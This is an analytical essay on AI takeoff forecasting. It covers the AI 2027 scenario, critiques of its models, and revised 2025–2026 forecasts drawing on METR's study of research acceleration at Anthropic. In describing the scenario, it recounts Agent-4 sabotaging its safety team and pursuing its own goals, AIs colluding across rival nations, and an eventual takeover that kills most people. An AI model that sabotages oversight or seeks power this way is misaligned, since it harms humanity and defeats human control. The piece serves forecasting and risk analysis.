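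The most important disagreement about takeoff is over the size of a number called r. Each time total research effort doubles, the value of the AIs' labour doubles r times. AIs that do their own research improve faster and faster, even on fixed hardware, if r is above 1, but the acceleration dies out if r is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds they build on, had estimated it at 2 and later at 1.2.

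AI 2027 argues that Davidson's measure is wrong, or at least incomplete. He mainly looks at how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old performance. But new algorithms also do things the old ones couldn't do with any amount of computing power, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This is a fair reason to use a higher number than Davidson's, but it doesn't show how much higher.

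Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch, put r near or below 1 after accounting for the computing power and data that research needs. They expected a software explosion to improve efficiency less than tenfold before it faded. They also suggested that AI might automate research after most other work, because research requires a broad set of abilities. In that case the economy would accelerate first, and GDP would be a better warning than Kokotajlo thought. Barnett had agreed with Kokotajlo on this question in 2020. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies have strong reasons to automate their own research early, have plenty of data on it, and can do it without robots.

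### Losing control in the race ending

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027, and in March its successor, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder, with a multiplier of 4. The multiplier reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September, when Agent-4 arrives. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It also has its own goals and plans to build a successor that shares them.

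OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work and asks the company to stop using it. Someone leaks their memo to the press. In October a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has a different ending for each result. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending and 6–4 to continue in the race ending. After the vote to continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which by December is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders.

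AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had "any plausible chance" of controlling their future. The open takeover comes two and a half years later, in mid-2030, when an AI that has replaced both the American and the Chinese systems kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 interview, Lifland explained the delay by saying the AIs are "not in a rush". They wait until they can almost certainly survive without people.

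The October vote is arguably a better candidate for the point of no return as Kokotajlo defined it in 2020. That definition concerns the people working to reduce AI risk, and after the vote OpenBrain's safety researchers can no longer change the decision. Government officials have longer to act. In November they turn down a Chinese offer of a treaty to pause AI development, and in December they could probably still switch Agent-5 off. The date therefore depends on whose influence one considers, as Zack Davis had objected, but either date falls more than two years before the takeover.

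### What the economy is doing

In AI 2027's scenario, the stock market rises 30 percent in 2026, and junior programmers have trouble finding work. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that by October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year but is well within its historical range, and economists disagree about how AI is affecting the economy. At that point, research at OpenBrain, the scenario's leading AI company, is 50 times as fast as it would be without AI.

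By December GDP is "ballooning", and by mid-2028 its growth is "stratospheric". Robots then build factories that build more robots, in zones that could double their output in about a year without outside trade. Over a few years economic growth speeds up roughly thirtyfold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude), so an economy that used to double every twenty years would double in about eight months.

The story follows the order Kokotajlo argued for in 2020 if control is lost in October, but the two events happen almost together if it is lost in December. Even then, GDP would be a poor warning, because statistical agencies publish a quarter's figures only after it ends, so the boom of late 2027 would first appear in them in 2028. The story shows that Kokotajlo could fit the order he expected into a detailed account without artificially holding down economic growth, but it isn't evidence that growth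 will lag, because he helped write it.

In the scenario, the multiplier gives much earlier warning than GDP, but hardly anyone can see it. When Agent-2 appears, only a small group at OpenBrain, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. GDP is public, but outsiders can learn a company's progress multiplier only if the company discloses it, and the company may not know it accurately.

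### Leads, spies and a stolen model

OpenBrain leaks far more than Kokotajlo's 2019 argument allowed for. Chinese spies have been inside the company for years. In February 2027, they use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in under two hours. The last spy passes on research secrets until August.

In AI 2027, China is about six months behind in mid-2026 and only two months behind by August 2027. The gap then widens to three months, mostly because China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20 percent. So OpenBrain keeps its lead through hardware rather than secrecy, which is closer to Christiano's view of what drives AI progress than to Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas.

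At 50 times the human pace, two months equal about eight years of unaided software research. That overstates the lead because the follower speeds up too, as Kokotajlo recognised in 2021. In August, China's multiplier is 10 and America's is 25.

OpenBrain never uses its lead to take over, but the lead matters because it is small. Those who want to keep using Agent-4 win the vote by arguing that China is just two months behind. As Kokotajlo had feared in 2019, the AI inside the leading project takes power, but it does so through a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which also has goals of its own.

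Some connections to the earlier debate are explicit. When American officials worry that a rogue AI might ally with a foreign power, a footnote compares this to Cortés's alliance with the enemies of the Aztecs and links to an older post by Kokotajlo. The discussion of robot factories links to an AI Impacts page that applies a version of Christiano's growth criterion to economic history. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander calls superintelligence a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons. The comparisons with the 2020 point of no return and the 2019 claims about spies are inferences from the plot.

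### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published the most detailed criticism of the modelling, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It examined the model used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. That model relies on the time horizon, the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR found that this had been doubling about every four months since 2024.

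Much of the critique concerns one of the curves used to extend that trend, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, infinitely many fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The time horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years, whether it starts at a minute or a day. titotal thought such a curve needed support from either a strong conceptual argument or a test against existing data, and found both inadequate. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, reports that its author had also distrusted the curve and gave it a probability of about zero when running the code.

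Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out, and had already released an updated model that dealt with some of its criticisms. titotal thought most of the objections still stood. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let people see and criticise the reasoning behind the scenario. Both could be right, since the best available model may still be too weak to base decisions on.

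The objection to the time-horizon curve doesn't affect the length of the takeoff, because *Takeoff Forecast* assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. If the coder arrives in 2030 instead, the year that follows could look much the same. But titotal's demand for justification or testing applies more strongly to the takeoff forecast. The timelines model could extend a trend in METR's measurements, while nobody has seen a company with a multiplier of 25 or 250. The timelines model also uses the takeoff forecast's idea that AI speeds up research, applying it to the period before the coder arrives.

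The story didn't come from either model, so a flaw in one doesn't automatically undo it. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but that both forecasts were done fairly late and mainly set out reasoning the authors already had. The models therefore can't count as independent support for the story. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

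## December 2025 to December 2026: revised models and the evidence so far

In December 2025 Kokotajlo's team replaced the two forecasts behind AI 2027 with a single model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes its three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AIs do all the research.

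The team estimated when the first stage would arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend and guessing how long a task an automated coder would have to handle. They adjusted the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with research along the way.

### Why coding automation moved back

With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model predicted one in January 2027, or in September 2028 if the time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, so the new date is between three and five years later.

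About two of the five years come from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model left out diminishing returns at this stage, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But under the diminishing returns used in the takeoff forecast, software progress depends on the factor by which total research grows. If a company's research effort is growing steadily and then doubles in speed, the company ends up with twice the total research it would otherwise have had. This gives software a one-time gain, after which it improves at its old rate.

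The old model also overrated AIs between those of 2025 and the superhuman coder. About half of this error came from a bug, and the rest from an optimistic way of filling in the intermediate values.

The other three years come in roughly equal parts from slower projected growth in chips and staff, from counting the computing power that experiments need, and from new parameter estimates. The team said better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

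Kokotajlo's forecast still depended heavily on the curve that titotal criticised. He reported that replacing it with a plain exponential trend would delay his date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034, or to 2030 if the time horizon kept doubling every four months.

### A slower median takeoff

In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last if better research taste is the only thing driving progress. If the first doubling takes four months, making research about a thousand times faster (ten doublings) takes 13 months under the old ratio and more than eight years under the new one. The actual difference between the models is smaller, because the new one also includes growing computing power and further gains from coding.

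The simulations vary widely around the median. With Lifland's settings, doublings get faster in 38 percent of them, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The result depends mostly on how quickly AIs improve at research taste. The team estimated that rate from how fast AIs had passed through the human range on other measures. This is a reasonable starting point, but research taste could easily be harder to learn than those other skills.

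Lifland thought the model was too slow in places, and raised his estimate of the chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusted the takeoff half of the model less than the timelines half, and didn't expect much evidence about takeoff to arrive in 2026. His intuition was still that events would follow AI 2027, but a year or two later.

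### From time horizons to coding uplift

Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had stayed on the fast trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough to lower his requirement for an automated coder. He now thought it would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

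The team was also checking AI 2027 against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. By August the range was 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. They saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

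That August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), gave most weight instead to the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough. It is easier to say how much AI would have to speed up engineers before their employer would rather lose them than the AI.

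The simplest version of the method takes uplift minus one, the extra speed that comes from AI, and assumes that it doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, and starting there would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, a figure from a METR experiment, as something like a lower bound. Starting there would lengthen the wait to about 44 months.

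Today's uplift is hard to measure. In February, METR (2026) called the data from its latest experiment unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. That probably removed some of the people who benefit most. Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people judging their own productivity. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, while estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gave reasons to suspect that even these figures were too high.

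### Revenue, and the case against GDP

The August update also used the leading AI company's revenue. That revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The team extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

This is compatible with Kokotajlo's 2020 case against GDP. One company's revenue reflects new capabilities much sooner than world output does, since customers can start paying for a model as soon as it is on sale. The August method also uses revenue only as evidence of what AI can do, and does not measure whether people still control it.

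A cruder forecast in the December post is closer to what he had criticised. The team took the leading AI companies' combined revenue, about $20 billion and growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, and projected that it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Kokotajlo called this a decent proxy for the arrival of human-level AI, though he trusted it less than the model. By his 2020 argument, the dangerous capabilities could arrive well before AI earns most of the world's income, so the date is better read as a late estimate.

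Kokotajlo's estimates from time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave about the same date for the automated coder, which made him somewhat more confident. He said he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. The inputs were still one person's guesses, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed its existing views.

### METR's study of Anthropic

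METR published much better evidence on November 5 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

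The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks have clear right answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Outsiders can now see an estimate of a company's research speed, which nobody outside OpenBrain could in AI 2027, but they can't check much of the evidence for it.

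Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, wrote in the subtitle of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". They inferred from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation gives only 1.3 with METR's lower estimate of 1.4.

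The 1.7 factor covers all AI progress, including gains from more computing power, whereas AI 2027's progress multiplier covers software alone. If software accounts for half of normal progress, as AI 2027 estimated, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as normal to produce an overall factor of 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration of research five months ahead of AI 2027. In August it had lagged further behind the scenario than any other measure. Some of that change must be real, but such a large swing in three months also means that nobody was measuring the acceleration well.

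All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also filtered the full model, keeping only the simulated runs in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. This last result deserves less weight because fewer than 4 percent of runs had reached 1.7 by then, even with Kokotajlo's settings, so the filter keeps a small and unusual set of runs from a model that had just failed a test. The authors looked for the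 cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

### Objections to the new dates

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had at first largely agreed with METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. He argued that they concern the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that is excellent at everything. That step may require data from the outside world that research inside a company cannot supply. He also thought more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training, was a likely cause of the acceleration.

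In *AI Takeoff*, LessWrong contributor ronbodkin (2026) modeled two kinds of research taste separately. One is predicting which small experiments will work at full scale, which a company can test. The other is knowing whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to test. In ronbodkin's model, top-expert AI arrives in June 2027 if AI improves at both as fast as Lifland and colleagues assume. If AI improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast, top-expert AI still arrives less than two years later, in February 2029.

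### Christiano and Erdil in November 2026

Christiano had argued for years that takeoff would be slow as measured by economic growth, but he now thought it might be very close. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview recorded after he had joined OpenAI's board, he put the chance that superintelligence would exist within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In this opening assessment he discussed what AIs could do and whether people could control them, without using economic growth as a measure.

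His forecast fits that criterion poorly. If world output grows by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. Superintelligence in 2027 would therefore be a slow takeoff in Christiano's old sense only if economic growth sped up almost at once but output still didn't double within a year, or if growth took several years to speed up. The second possibility is close to what Kokotajlo argued in 2020, because people could lose control during the delay.

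Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, remained more sceptical. In 2025 he had estimated that the feedback from AI research was near or below the level needed for an intelligence explosion. He debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about whether AIs working with fixed computing power and data could keep speeding up research through many orders of magnitude. Both thought the gap between their probabilities mattered less than it looked, because even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan.

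### Flat growth and faster research

World economic growth has barely changed. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1 percent. AI revenue is still too small to change that directly. If the $20 billion in the December calculation grew 4.1 times in a year, the increase would be about 0.06 percent of a $100 trillion economy. Investment in data centres and productivity gains among customers add more, but far less than the jump to 9 percent growth that Kokotajlo said he would count as an acceleration.

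This supports the more modest part of his 2020 argument. Anyone watching only world output would have missed a possible doubling in the pace of AI progress at a leading company. Some of the people he argued with in 2020 had expected growth to reach 8 percent by 2025 if transformative AI was coming by 2032. Growth was far below that, so by their reasoning transformative AI by 2032 should now look much less likely. Evidence from inside AI companies has instead made many forecasters think it more likely. But he had also criticised the inference from the quiet economy of 2020 that transformative AI was more than five years away, and that conclusion turned out to be correct.

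His bolder claim was that a point of no return would probably come before growth accelerates. A year of ordinary growth can't test this, because everyone would expect ordinary growth before such a point, and Kokotajlo thinks it could continue for a while afterwards. Faster research doesn't settle the matter either, because a point of no return depends on what other people can still do about AI companies' progress, and the speed of research doesn't measure that.

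Some of the November evidence suggests they can still do a good deal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) listed the point of no return separately from changes in the physical world and from a visible takeover, and thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would pass it during 2027. Kokotajlo told Erdil that people would probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially, which implies he thought slowing down could still help.

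Cotra, who had once defined transformative AI by economic growth, suggested a measure that falls between research speed and GDP. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes estimating how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. This measure should rise before world output does, because invention comes before mass production, and it would show whether faster AI research was changing anything outside computers. It could still rise too late to warn of the political routes to losing control that Kokotajlo described in 2020.

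By August 2026 his team had also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for using the influence people still have. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and pointed readers to *AI 2040* for the agreement. They warned that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that if a company trained one soon, China could probably steal the method for building it.
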